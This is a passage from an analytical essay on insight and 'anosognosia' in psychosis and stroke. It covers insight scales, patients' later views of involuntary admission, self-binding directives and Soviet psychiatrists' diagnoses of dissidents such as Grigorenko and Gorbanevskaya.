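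The difference between left and right only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04) and comes from about ten people, so it needs replication. Neglect cannot be the whole explanation, because the patients overrated themselves beforehand on both sides. Gainotti cites studies in which patients kept denying the weakness even when the examiner brought the weak limb over to their good side to show them.

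The largest study of the brain damage is by Pacella and colleagues, who compared scans of 95 unaware patients and 79 aware ones. Two of the researchers independently traced the damaged areas without knowing which group each patient was in. Unawareness was associated with damage to three systems: one that plans and monitors movement, one for emotion and memory, and one that directs attention to what matters. Damage to any one system alone was not enough to explain unawareness. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used a similar method and also linked the condition to several networks.

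Pacella and colleagues counted patients as unaware if they scored 2 or 3 on Bisiach's scale, so some "unaware" patients admitted that they were paralysed once the examiner had shown them.

### Scales for psychosis

Psychiatrists began to build detailed scales for insight in the late 1980s. In 1989 Joseph McEvoy and his colleagues published the Insight and Treatment Attitudes Questionnaire, an interview about whether patients think they have a mental illness and need treatment for it. They defined insight partly by whether a patient's judgement of his own experiences matched that of the professionals treating him. By that definition, a patient who disagrees with his doctors lacks insight even if the doctors are wrong.

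Anthony David proposed in 1990 that insight comes in degrees, and divided it into the three parts that psychiatrists still use, including awareness of illness and acceptance of treatment. His interview, the Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, now has an expanded version with eleven items. Xavier Amador and his colleagues published the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder in 1993. Interviewers using it ask about the illness in general, the effects of medication and the social consequences of the disorder, and then about particular symptoms.

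Max Birchwood and his colleagues designed a shorter scale with eight statements, which patients fill in themselves. Patients say whether they agree, for example, that their stay in hospital is necessary, that the doctor is right to prescribe them medication, and that someone who said they had a mental illness would be right. A well person whom doctors had locked up by mistake would truthfully disagree with all three, and so would get a low score for insight.

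Researchers sometimes acknowledge that they are measuring disagreement. *Assessing cognitive insight in nonpsychiatric individuals and outpatients with schizophrenia in Taiwan* opens with the observation that people diagnosed with schizophrenia often disagree with professionals about their experiences and their need for treatment, and that this is usually called "poor insight".

The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale has fifteen statements about how patients treat their own beliefs in general, with no reference to a diagnosis. Some measure how willing patients are to consider that they might be wrong, and others measure how sure they are of their own judgement. The score is the willingness minus the certainty. This avoids rewarding agreement with the doctor, but it also counts certainty against a patient who has good evidence for what he believes. The scale also seems to measure something other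 than awareness of illness. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition*, describe a French study in which patients' scores on Beck's scale got worse over a year while their awareness of illness on Amador's scale improved.

### Which answers can be checked

What matters for any item on these scales is whether someone can establish the right answer without using the patient's agreement.

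| What the patient has to judge | Who asks | Independent marker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he can move his left arm | Examiners in stroke studies | A strength test |
| How well he could button a shirt | Examiners in stroke studies | Watching him try |
| How many words he has just remembered | Researchers on self-assessment in schizophrenia | His test score |
| Whether his neighbours really are plotting against him | Interviewers using David's or Amador's scale | Sometimes: enquiries among the neighbours, or details that could not be true |
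| Whether a voice or belief comes from a mental illness | Users of David's, Amador's and Birchwood's scales | Usually none apart from the diagnosis |
| Whether medication has helped him | Interviewers using Amador's scale | Partly: records of his symptoms with and without it, though he knows the side effects best |
| Whether he needs treatment | Users of McEvoy's, David's and Birchwood's scales | None that settles it, because the answer also depends on what he values |

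The items about particular symptoms are the best of the psychiatric ones. Amador's interviewers are supposed to establish that the patient has a symptom before they rate whether he is aware of it, much as a neurologist tests a stroke patient's arm before judging whether he knows it is weak. If a man says that his neighbours have replaced all his organs without leaving a scar, a scan can show that he is wrong, and it then makes sense to ask whether he knows it. But the same interviewer often decides both that a belief is a delusion and that the patient is unaware of this, so a mistake about the belief also makes her rating of his awareness wrong.

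The items about illness in general are harder to check. A patient might agree that he hears a voice nobody else can hear and that it troubles him, but think it comes from grief. If he is wrong, no test on the ward will show it, so the interviewer has to score him against her own view of the cause.

Whether a patient needs treatment is only partly a medical question. A doctor may be able to predict how likely he is to relapse without the tablets, but she has no test for whether a lower risk of relapse is worth sleeping through most of the day. The expanded version of David's schedule also scores compliance with treatment, so a patient who takes his tablets just to get home sooner may gain points for insight.

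### How common is it?

Textbooks usually say that 97% of patients with acute schizophrenia lack insight. This is the most famous figure on the subject, and it comes from the World Health Organization's International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which compared patients in nine countries around 1970. Rose and Harvey, in *Anosognosia in schizophrenia*, report that lack of insight was the most common sign of the illness in that study.

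The researchers used "lack of insight" to mean that patients did not realise how implausible their psychotic experiences were, but a person can realise this and still reject the diagnosis. The figure also depends on who received the diagnosis, and psychiatrists at the study's Moscow centre diagnosed schizophrenia more broadly than those at most other centres. Most importantly, the figure covers only people whom psychiatrists considered ill, so it cannot show that denying illness is evidence of it.

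Later estimates vary widely. Chen and Gao give a range of 50 to 80% for people with schizophrenia, while *Is anosognosia a delusion, a negative symptom, or a cognitive deficit?* gives 57 to 98%. In *Anosognosia*, Silver and Hancq (2023) estimate that about 60% have some degree of unawareness and 30% have no awareness at all. They also cite a study in which 60% of patients were unaware of their delusions but only 40% were unaware of their hallucinations. Part of that gap may come from the definition of a delusion, since a person can hear a voice and know it isn't real but can hardly hold a delusion while knowing it is false.

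### What insight scores go with

If poor insight comes from damaged thinking, patients who do badly on tests of memory, attention and planning should also score badly for insight. They do, but only slightly. Chen and Gao compare three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies:

| Studies pooled | Size of the correlation between insight and cognition |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.17 overall, and 0.23 for a card-sorting test |
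| 72 (5,429 people) | 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the ability tested |
| 123 (14,932 people) | 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the ability tested |

A correlation of 0.17 means that differences in cognition account for about 3% of the differences in insight, and a correlation of 0.13 means they account for less than 2%. The largest analysis found the weakest correlations, whereas larger and better studies should have found stronger ones if poor measurement had been masking a strong link. The ability to work out what other people are thinking was slightly more strongly correlated with insight, at 0.23.

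In the largest analysis, lack of insight correlated most strongly with delusions and hallucinations, at 0.28. Some of this correlation must come from how researchers define insight, since the more firmly a patient holds a delusion, the less he can regard it as a symptom.

Chen and Gao think the missing explanation is *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking, and in particular the ability to fit one's experiences into a coherent story about oneself. Researchers measure this ability by asking patients to tell their life stories and rating the transcripts. In a study of 324 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, those with good insight had higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for symptom severity.

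Chen and Gao's idea that insight depends on metacognition is plausible, but their own example of metacognition is a patient who says of his voices that "these are symptoms of my illness". If raters give credit for statements like that, patients who accept the diagnosis will get higher ratings for both metacognition and insight, and the two ratings will correlate whether or not insight depends on metacognition. Chen and Gao also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the full chain they propose, from basic cognition through metacognition to insight.

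The meta-analysis of brain scans that Chen and Gao cite connects insight with areas spread across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes and the cerebellum, and no single area accounts for much of it. Silver and Hancq list more than a dozen regions in which studies have found less grey matter in people with poor insight. These are average differences between groups, so a doctor can't tell from one person's scan whether he is unaware of an illness. The same is true of stroke, since Pacella and colleagues needed 174 patients to find their pattern, but a neurologist can show without a scan that a stroke patient is wrong about his arm.

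Patients with poor insight also tend to take medication less reliably and to have more relapses and readmissions. Chen and Gao report the direction of these links but not their size. The link with medication is partly circular, because several of the scales include questions about treatment. A patient who says he doesn't need the tablets loses points for insight and is also less likely to take them. The link with relapse is harder to dismiss, because a relapse is a separate event that happens later. The link could still have several causes. For instance, patients with more severe symptoms tend to have less insight and may relapse more often for other reasons.

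Patients who are more aware of being ill tend to be slightly more depressed and to rate their quality of life lower. Both links are much stronger in people who believe the stigma attached to mental illness. A person who wrongly believed that he had schizophrenia would probably be depressed about it as well, so the depression is not good evidence that these patients are right about being ill.

### The dispute over the word "anosognosia"

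The strongest official support for using the neurological term "anosognosia" comes from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In a passage that Silver and Hancq quote, the DSM-5 describes a patient's failure to recognise the illness as "typically a symptom of schizophrenia itself rather than a coping strategy" and as comparable to the unawareness that follows brain damage.

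Rose and Harvey note that the manual also lists lack of insight as a feature that supports a diagnosis of schizophrenia. This could be reasonable when a doctor is deciding between two illnesses. A patient who definitely has hallucinations and thinks they are real may be more likely to have schizophrenia than a condition in which people usually recognise that their hallucinations aren't real. But lack of insight is not a reasonable basis for deciding whether someone is ill at all, since nearly everyone who is well would reject the diagnosis too.

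Silver and Hancq wrote their summary for the Treatment Advocacy Center, an American organisation that campaigns for better access to treatment for severe mental illness, including involuntary treatment. They describe anosognosia as a biological condition and distinguish it from denial. A person in denial knows that something about his mind has changed but won't call it an illness, whereas a person with anosognosia is typically unaware of any change. A doctor who kept to this useful distinction would have to ask the patient what he had noticed, not just whether he accepted the diagnosis.

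But two of their illustrations apply equally to someone who is right. In one, a speaker asked an audience who would take insulin if they were certain they did not have diabetes, and nobody raised a hand. In the other, from Amador, the reader imagines a court order, signed by his family, that bars him from his own home. Both explain well why arguing with a deluded person is useless. But a person who really does not have diabetes would also refuse insulin, and the reader in Amador's story really does live in the house.

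Rose and Harvey have better evidence, because they compare what patients believe about themselves with something researchers can score. They call the agreement between the two *introspective accuracy*. In one experiment, people with schizophrenia and people with bipolar disorder sorted 64 cards by a rule they had to work out. After each card, they said whether they had got it right and how confident they were, and then the researchers told them whether they were right. Both groups overestimated their performance from card to card. At the end, the overall ratings given by people with bipolar disorder closely followed the feedback, while those given by people with schizophrenia followed their own earlier guesses and were unrelated to the feedback.

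In another study, participants answered 90 short surveys over 30 days. Some people with schizophrenia were at home alone in more than 90% of the surveys. They rated their ability to take buses, bank in person and shop in stores higher than participants who went out more rated theirs. Rose and Harvey also describe patients who report that they are taking their medication when they only keep it at home. Researchers can check these claims without asking whether the patient accepts a diagnosis.

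This is the closest that research on psychosis comes to the experiments with gloves and cutlery. It shows that many people with schizophrenia misjudge their own performance and learn little from correction, and that reasonable disagreement cannot explain all of this. But the results are averages, and healthy people who do badly at something tend to overrate themselves too. Someone may also be bad at judging how well he sorts cards and still be right that his tablets do him more harm than good.

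Critics offer several explanations for a patient's refusal other than unawareness. One is stigma. A patient may know that something is wrong but reject the label because he fears losing his job or his self-respect, and *Study protocol of a randomised clinical trial* lists such self-protection among the main theories of poor insight. Another is culture, since not everyone thinks of voices or strange beliefs as a disease of the brain. A third is a reasonable judgement that the treatment isn't worth its side effects. All of these can lower a patient's score on the usual scales. The medical ethicist Laura Guidry-Grimes objects more generally that experts do not agree on what insight consists of and that the concept undermines patients' own perspectives.

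David and Kevin Ariyo replied to her in *Insight is a useful construct in clinical assessments if used wisely*, arguing that she overlooks thirty years of research with standardised scales, which has linked insight to symptoms, cognition and the course of the illness. They are right that the scales measure something real, since scores that reflected only random disagreement would not predict anything. But the links are mostly weak, some result from the questions themselves, and a scale that predicts relapse on average can still be wrong about a particular patient who disputes his diagnosis.

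Insight in psychosis may change with physical treatment, as it does with cold water after a stroke. Silver and Hancq cite a review of thirteen randomised trials in which people with schizophrenia gained insight after at least ten sessions of weak electrical stimulation of the brain. This supports a biological cause, but less clearly than the stroke result does, because the stimulation may also have eased the symptoms, while BM's arm stayed paralysed throughout.

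The word "anosognosia" fits a patient who cannot recognise symptoms that someone else has established, even when he has every reason to. This is probably true of many people with psychosis. But the word is misleading as a general name for rejecting a psychiatric diagnosis, because it suggests that a doctor has tested for the illness the way one tests a stroke patient's arm for paralysis.

Silver and Hancq accept that someone should not be diagnosed with anosognosia just because he has different beliefs about the cause of his symptoms or the right treatment. They describe a proposal much like Aftab's definition, but it also requires the patient to accept that he needs to restore what he has lost. Delusional explanations do not count under the proposal, and they are identified partly by whether they differ from those of the patient's family and local culture. This would not protect a man whose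 unusual explanation is correct, though it would protect one who shares his community's belief in spirits.

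## What patients say before and after treatment they refused

The insight scales compare a patient's view of himself with his doctor's. A researcher can also compare the patient's own views at different times. A patient may refuse treatment in March and say in June that he had needed it. Or he may have written the previous autumn that he would one day refuse, and that his doctors should treat him anyway. In both cases the patient himself, and not only his doctor, supports the claim that he lacked insight.

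### Stone's "thank you" theory

Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, based a standard for involuntary commitment on the patient's later view. He set it out in *Mental Health and Law: A System in Transition* (1975) and called it the "Thank You Theory". In a review of the book, Peele (1976) describes the standard as whether the patient, once he had recovered his rationality, would thank the people who locked him up and treated him against his will.

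Doctors have to decide on treatment before the patient can thank them for it, so Stone gave them a test they could apply in advance. Robitscher, another reviewer, quotes the test, which is whether a reasonable person with the same illness and suffering would give up some freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment with known results in similar cases. Stone also required that the illness be serious and reliably diagnosed, that the patient be incompetent to refuse, and that the institution be decent. Under these conditions, a doctor has to establish the illness before she can appeal to the patient's future gratitude. She also needs to know what earlier patients said once they had recovered.

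### What patients said later

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to a psychiatric hospital in Pennsylvania or Virginia. They interviewed 270 of them again some weeks after discharge, when they were under no legal compulsion to accept treatment. Of 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it (5%) changed their minds in the other direction.

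The 52% includes people who had come in voluntarily despite thinking they didn't need to. Among those who had denied needing hospital and been held involuntarily, 61% still thought they hadn't needed it. Of the same 64 patients, 23 had also denied at admission that they had a mental illness. Doctors would be especially likely to say these patients lacked insight, but only 8 (35%) later said they had needed to be there.

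Some of the patients who never changed their minds may have been right. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and had no way to identify mistaken admissions. At admission, the patients who said they didn't need hospital had milder symptoms on average than those who said they did.

Patients might also have given kinder answers at home because they were in a better mood. But a better mood should have improved their view of the whole admission, and they reported just as much coercion and unfairness as before. Gardner and colleagues found little sign of gratitude, even among coerced patients who now thought they had needed hospital. They could not rule out that some patients had mixed feelings all along but would not admit it while others were pressing them to go in. Those patients would have had more insight at admission than they showed.

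Edelsohn and Hiday (1990), in *Civil Commitment*, telephoned people living in the community in North Carolina six months after a court hearing on whether to commit them. Of the 187 who answered, 54% thought they should have been in hospital, and 35% remembered thinking so at the time. Only a quarter thought they had been dangerous, although the law required this for commitment. The sample came from 1,226 people and left out anyone who was back in hospital or in prison at six months.

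The largest study is *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010). Involuntary patients in eleven European countries rated their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The researchers counted any score above 5 as "right".

| Study | When patients answered | Number who answered | Thought they had needed hospital, or that admission was right |
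|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Some weeks after discharge | 64 who had denied needing hospital | 52% |
| Edelsohn and Hiday | Six months after the hearing, in the community | 187 of 1,226 | 54% |
| Priebe and colleagues | One month after admission, when half were still in hospital | 1,732 of 4,651 | 55% |
| Priebe and colleagues | Three months after admission, when 14% were still in hospital | 1,497 of 4,651 | 63% |

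Besides the 63% who approved of their admission, about 11% chose the neutral midpoint and 27% scored it below that. Missing patients create more uncertainty than the neutral answers do. Of the 4,651 who were eligible, 728 had left before anyone could ask them, 771 were too unwell, 826 refused, and more dropped out later. The true approval rate at three months would be about 20% if every missing patient disapproved and 88% if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, and Priebe and colleagues found that the patients they followed up resembled those they had first interviewed on the few characteristics they measured. But patients who refused to speak to researchers may well have been angrier than those who agreed.

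Approval doesn't always keep rising. In a linked study at other English hospitals, after one month 45% of patients thought their admission had been right, and after three months 50% did. When the researchers interviewed 396 of the English patients a year after admission, 40% thought so.

The share of patients who approved of their admission at three months also ranged from 46% in Sweden to 86% in Italy. Priebe and colleagues still found these differences after allowing for diagnosis, symptoms and living situation. If patients objected only because they were ill, one would expect the figures to be closer together. Some of the variation probably comes from how hospitals treat people. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016) reanalysed the data from ten countries in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, and found that 58% of patients whom staff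 had forcibly medicated approved of their admission at three months, compared with 65% of the others. Katsakou and her colleagues interviewed patients about their reasons, and those who thought their admission was wrong said that less coercive help could have dealt with their problems. A patient can believe this and still agree that he was ill.

Priebe and colleagues suggest instead that patients with schizophrenia approved less often because they more often lack insight. This may be true of many. But if a doctor explains every later disapproval this way, disapproval can never count against her diagnosis. The "thank you" theory is a test only if she treats a missing thank-you as evidence against her.

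### Agreeing in order to go home

A patient's agreement is much weaker evidence of what he thinks while the hospital can still detain him. In *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward*, one man explains that if he refused treatment, the staff could lock him up for months and inject him by force. He doesn't think he needs the drugs, but "I suppose now I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue". If a researcher had asked him on the ward whether his admission was right, he might have said yes.

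When patients say they needed hospital, their statement is weaker evidence if it could help them get out. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of patients who needed hospital say so on the ward, and that 75% of those who didn't need it say the same in order to get out. Patients who needed hospital are then only 1.2 times as likely to say so as those who didn't (the likelihood ratio), so the statement is almost no evidence of need. If the figures fall to 70% and 10% at home, where patients have nothing to gain by agreeing, the ratio is 7. The pressure to agree can be far worse than on an ordinary ward, as it was for Soviet dissidents whose release depended on recanting.

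This is a weakness of studies that ask patients just before they leave. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals said at discharge that they had needed to be there, and more than a third said they were pleased about it. Some no doubt meant it, but these answers can't show how many.

A better study would check that patients had recovered their judgement, then question them at home through an interviewer who has no connection with the hospital and promises not to pass on the answers. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London checked for this recovery in 94 patients who had lacked decision-making capacity on admission. They tested capacity again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first, and then asked whether the doctors had made the right decisions. Of the 35 patients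 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said yes, compared with 20 of the 49 (41%) who had not regained it and could answer. This is the best support for the "thank you" theory. However, the capacity test partly measures whether patients accept that they are ill, which must account for some of the gap, and many of the patients had not yet gone home.

Asking about the facts of the case separately from the label would also help. In *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) asked nine Danish patients with schizophrenia how they would react to meeting someone in the condition described in their own hospital charts. To answer, a patient has to judge the behaviour by his own standards, but he doesn't first have to concede anything about himself.

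The hardest comparison group to find is people who refused hospital and stayed out. If most of them recovered just as well and were glad that nobody had forced them, the thanks of treated patients would be weaker evidence for forced treatment. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to the two groups at random, but courts sometimes create such groups. Judges in North Carolina released about twice as many people as psychiatrists recommended, and a researcher could follow those released against psychiatrists' advice.

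### Directives written in advance

A person's earlier view has one clear advantage over his later one, because the treatment in dispute can't have produced it. A *self-binding directive*, also called a Ulysses contract, is a statement that someone makes when well, asking for treatment during a future episode even if she then refuses it. It usually works like this:

1. While she is well, she and her treatment team go over her past episodes. They write down how a relapse begins and what care she wants.
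2. She and a member of the team both sign. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, gives this as a difference from ordinary psychiatric directives, which a patient can sign alone.
3. When the signs of relapse appear, clinicians examine her and seek legal authority to treat her. She cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances she wrote it for.
4. After she recovers, she and the team review what happened, and she can change the directive or withdraw it.

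The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the regular procedure for compulsory care. A public prosecutor prepares the request, and an independent psychiatrist sees the patient and reports on the symptoms, the diagnosis and how the disorder leads to a risk of harm. A judge then decides whether the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of serious harm, and whether the proposed care is proportionate and a last resort.

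A self-binding directive can bring treatment forward. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One psychiatrist described a patient whose directive set criteria he would meet before he reached the usual legal threshold of harm. A psychologist had a patient who asked for medication as soon as possible, because past delays had sometimes doubled her stay. Another patient used his directive to avoid a hospital where he knew too many people. The researchers found the patients they interviewed through clinicians, so people who regretted signing a directive may be missing.

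Very few Dutch patients have written a directive, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Van Melle and colleagues partly blame the slow, complicated authorisation procedure. Nauta and Meynen reported in 2025 that compulsory care overall has not fallen under the new law, although reducing it was a central aim. This is weak evidence against directives, since so few people have them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* reports that researchers from four European universities think the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. They based this view on published arguments and interviews, which cannot show whether patients with directives do better than similar patients without them.

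Dutch law also gives more weight to a patient's earlier request for treatment than to her earlier refusal of it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that anyone in the Netherlands can refuse treatment in advance. But if a person has a mental health condition and poses a risk of harm, doctors can override that refusal once the criteria for compulsory care are met. A patient's earlier view is not an independent check on doctors if it counts as her real view only when she agreed with them.

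### Who wants one, and who doesn't

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) thought it was a bad one. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged a yes. The response rate was under 6%, and people who reject their diagnosis are unlikely to join a bipolar charity's mailing list. The survey shows that many people want this for themselves, but it can't show what most patients want.

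The researchers had usable written reasons from 565 people. Of the 463 who supported directives, 411 (89%) said their thinking is distorted when they are ill. One said that she becomes suicidal in every episode, is convinced that this is what she truly wants, and is extraordinarily grateful afterwards to be alive. Many of the supporters knew from experience what they were asking for, since 36% had been compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 25% of those who rejected directives.

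Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, such as changing their mind and forgetting to update the document. Twenty-six objected that what they think when unwell is still valid. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and was far more destructive when depressed, but expected any psychiatrist to want the directive to cover mania too. Another objection, also from 26 people, was that directives would violate their rights or show them too little respect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Gergel and colleagues are right that the survey is a problem for those who consider all involuntary treatment a violation of human rights, since many patients ask for such treatment. But the supporters speak only for themselves, and their answers don't justify imposing a directive on the person who values her mania.

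### What keeps a directive open to correction

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes, "If I say I don't need treatment, treat me." This directive takes her refusal as a sign of illness, even though she would say the same thing if she were well. A better directive names signs that other people can check. She might write that her relapses begin with several nights of almost no sleep and a burst of spending, and ask her husband to call the clinic if he sees both.

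Suppose that in any given week the chance of a relapse is 5%, and that these two signs together are thirty times as likely in a relapse as in an ordinary week. When her husband sees them, the chance rises to about 61%. Her refusal to go to hospital hardly changes this, since she would probably refuse either way. There is still a 39% chance that she is not relapsing and the signs have another cause, perhaps a new baby and a recent house move. So someone has to examine her now and be willing to conclude that she is well.

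It is harder to settle when a directive should take effect. Dutch patients like directives because doctors can step in early, but the earlier doctors do so, the more likely it is that the patient can still decide for herself. Some scholars would enforce a directive even then. Most respondents to the British survey seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost the capacity to decide, and they expected that change to be clear. The change may not always be clear. One respondent reported having been unwell "but still perfectly able to make my own decisions".

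The patient must also be able to withdraw the directive when she is well. If her doctor treats the withdrawal as the first sign of a relapse, she can never get out of it. A superintelligence told to treat every revocation as temptation would put a whole people in that position. The doctor can avoid this by checking her sleep and spending and testing whether she understands what she is giving up. The directive ends if these checks find nothing wrong.

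## How Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents

From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with illnesses so mild that their families and colleagues had often noticed nothing wrong.

### Sluggish schizophrenia

Andrei Snezhnevsky dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years and ran the Institute for Psychiatry of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences from 1962 until his death in 1987. He taught that schizophrenia was much more common than doctors had thought, because it could begin with mild symptoms and progress only later. His school called one slow, mild form *sluggish schizophrenia*. According to Van Voren's *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011), patients with this diagnosis could function almost normally in society. Some seemed merely neurotic. Others had paranoid symptoms, meaning they overrated their own importance and might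 have grandiose ideas about reforming society. The signs could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance".

Snezhnevsky also held that patients of the paranoid kind kept some insight into their condition, so a psychiatrist could diagnose a dissident whether or not he denied being ill. The psychiatrist could attribute a denial to failed insight, or take the dissident's admission that he had not been himself lately as a sign that he had kept some.

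Psychiatrists could not tell ill dissidents from well ones by their desire for reform or their perseverance. The authorities arrested people for criticising the government, often after warning them to stop, so nearly everyone they sent for examination had both traits, whether ill or well.

In 1987 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* asked two psychiatrists how someone could be mentally ill without the people around him noticing. One of them, Marat Vartanyan, replied that such a man might be normal on every other subject, and perhaps cleverer than you, but that if you mentioned his favourite one, "his pathological obsessions flare up wildly". Some people do have delusions about a single subject, but a man's excitement about a political idea does not show that the idea is a delusion. A doctor has to show that something is wrong with the idea or with how the man arrived at it.

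Snezhnevsky's followers also overdiagnosed schizophrenia in many people who were not dissidents. Van Voren cites Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran, two researchers in Canada who reviewed a leading Soviet psychiatric journal's articles on schizophrenia from 1978 and 1983. They concluded that doctors elsewhere would probably have diagnosed many of the patients with depression, anxiety or a personality disorder. When researchers in the World Health Organization's pilot study ran patients' symptoms through a computer program, it reclassified schizophrenia cases from Moscow as non-psychotic far more often than those from any other country.

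The young Ukrainian psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman wrote a report concluding that doctors had confined Grigorenko for political reasons. University of Virginia School of Law's *Semyon Gluzman and the Unraveling of Soviet Psychiatry* records that a court sentenced Gluzman in 1972 to seven years in a labour camp and three of exile. Gluzman (2001), in *Law and Psychiatry*, says he is surprised at how much attention Western colleagues have paid to sluggish schizophrenia. He thinks such concepts only disguised a decision that society had already made about people who thought differently, rather than leading doctors into bad diagnoses.

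Soviet psychiatrists gave dissidents a variety of diagnoses. The U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Abuse of Psychiatry for Political Repression in the Soviet Union* (1972) reprints the Serbsky Institute's 1964 diagnosis of Grigorenko as "paranoid development of the personality", with reformist ideas and hardened arteries in the brain. The mathematician Alexander Yesenin-Volpin, whom the authorities confined five times between 1949 and 1968, told the committee that his doctors had changed his diagnosis from paranoid to simple schizophrenia. Psychiatrists would still have had other labels to use without sluggish schizophrenia, but a label for people who seemed well must have made dissidents easier to diagnose.

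### From the charge to the verdict

The standard charges against dissidents were anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda (Article 70 of the Russian criminal code, punishable by up to seven years) and slander of the Soviet state (Article 190-1, up to three years). An investigator could order a psychiatric examination of the accused. Many of the best-known dissidents went to the Serbsky Institute, where Daniil Lunts ran the department for political cases.

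The institute nominally belonged to the Ministry of Health, but Grigorenko (1969) says in *Grigorenko on the SPH, December 1969* that he had more than once seen Lunts arrive at work in the uniform of a colonel in the KGB, the security police. ("SPH" stands for special psychiatric hospital.) Yesenin-Volpin thought that a telephone call from the KGB could settle a diagnosis. Neither man could have heard such a call, though Lunts's findings did sometimes change when it suited the authorities. *Dissenters declared mentally ill, July 1969* (1969), in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reports that he had once declared Alexei Dobrovolsky insane. In 1967, when the authorities wanted to use Dobrovolsky's testimony against another dissident, the experts found him normal. Dobrovolsky may have recovered by then, so the change proves little by itself.

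Grigorenko describes a more telling case from his first stay, in 1964. Yury Grimm, a crane driver, had circulated leaflets with a caricature of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. By Grigorenko's account, the investigator and the doctor talked to Grimm only about recanting, and the doctor threatened to shut him away for ever among "loonies" if he refused. Grimm recanted and got three years in a labour camp. If this account is right, the doctors were prepared to let his diagnosis depend on whether he recanted, and when he did, they treated him as sane and therefore guilty.

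Grigorenko also tried to predict what the doctors would conclude about the eleven men on the ward. He expected them to find three men insane, himself included, because the investigators had found no usable evidence against those three. He says this is what happened. He expected the doctors to find several of the others sane, although these men were pretending to be mad, some of them skilfully.

A finding of insanity also made the court's job easier. Prosecutors used Article 190-1 to charge people with knowingly spreading false statements. Yesenin-Volpin explained that if the accused was insane, the court ignored what he had believed and had only to find that the statements were false. It could try him in his absence, and his lawyer did not have to meet him. Charles Fairbanks told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs of another advantage, which was that confinement in a hospital had no fixed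 term.

Grigorenko's second case went through all these stages. In autumn 1969 the Serbsky doctors kept him for 28 days before their commission met. They isolated him for the first week and told the nurses his first name and patronymic but not his surname. They X-rayed his chest and spine and recorded his brain's electrical activity twice. A psychologist asked him to keep subtracting 17 from 200. He got down to 13, suspected a mistake, and divided 200 by 17, which confirmed his answer. Grigorenko thought the Moscow doctors learned nothing important that the Tashkent commission had not known when it found him sane.

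Grigorenko's trial took place in Tashkent in February 1970, without him. His wife, Zinaida, wrote that the case filled 21 volumes and that the court examined three of the 300 documents it declared criminal. One was an open letter to the head of the KGB in which he complained that agents were following him and opening his post. The court's psychiatric expert called it a clear indication of his illness. His estimate that twenty people were employed to watch him might reasonably make a doctor suspect paranoia, but the court could have checked his account with the police. He described reporting one of his followers to them, and said they realised that the man was from the KGB and refused to give his name.

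*The trial of P.G. Grigorenko, February 1970* (1970), in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reports that a witness who had seen Grigorenko once, outside a courthouse, and had thought him normal, said in court that he had not seemed so. Professor Detengof, who had signed the Tashkent finding that Grigorenko was sane, now called that finding incorrect. Two anonymous psychiatrists quoted by van Voren suggest a possible reason. They say Soviet psychiatric institutions were informally ranked, with the research institutes at the top, and a doctor lower down who altered a diagnosis from above seemed to be attacking his superiors. The defence asked for a third commission to resolve the contradiction, and the judge refused.

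### What the examiners wrote about denial

In August 1968, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, a poet and translator, took her three-month-old baby to a demonstration on Red Square against the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The authorities let her go home with her mother, but they arrested her in December 1969 and charged her under Article 190-1. The Senate committee printed the Serbsky Institute's report on her, dated 6 April 1970, which shows in detail how psychiatrists could make a denial part of a diagnosis.

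The report does describe signs of a past illness. In 1955 she tried to kill herself and for two weeks heard "voices from the ceiling". In 1959 she spent two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, unable to bear touching paper or bedclothes. A clinic diagnosed schizophrenia that year, long before she came into conflict with the government. These are independent markers of illness, at least in the 1950s.

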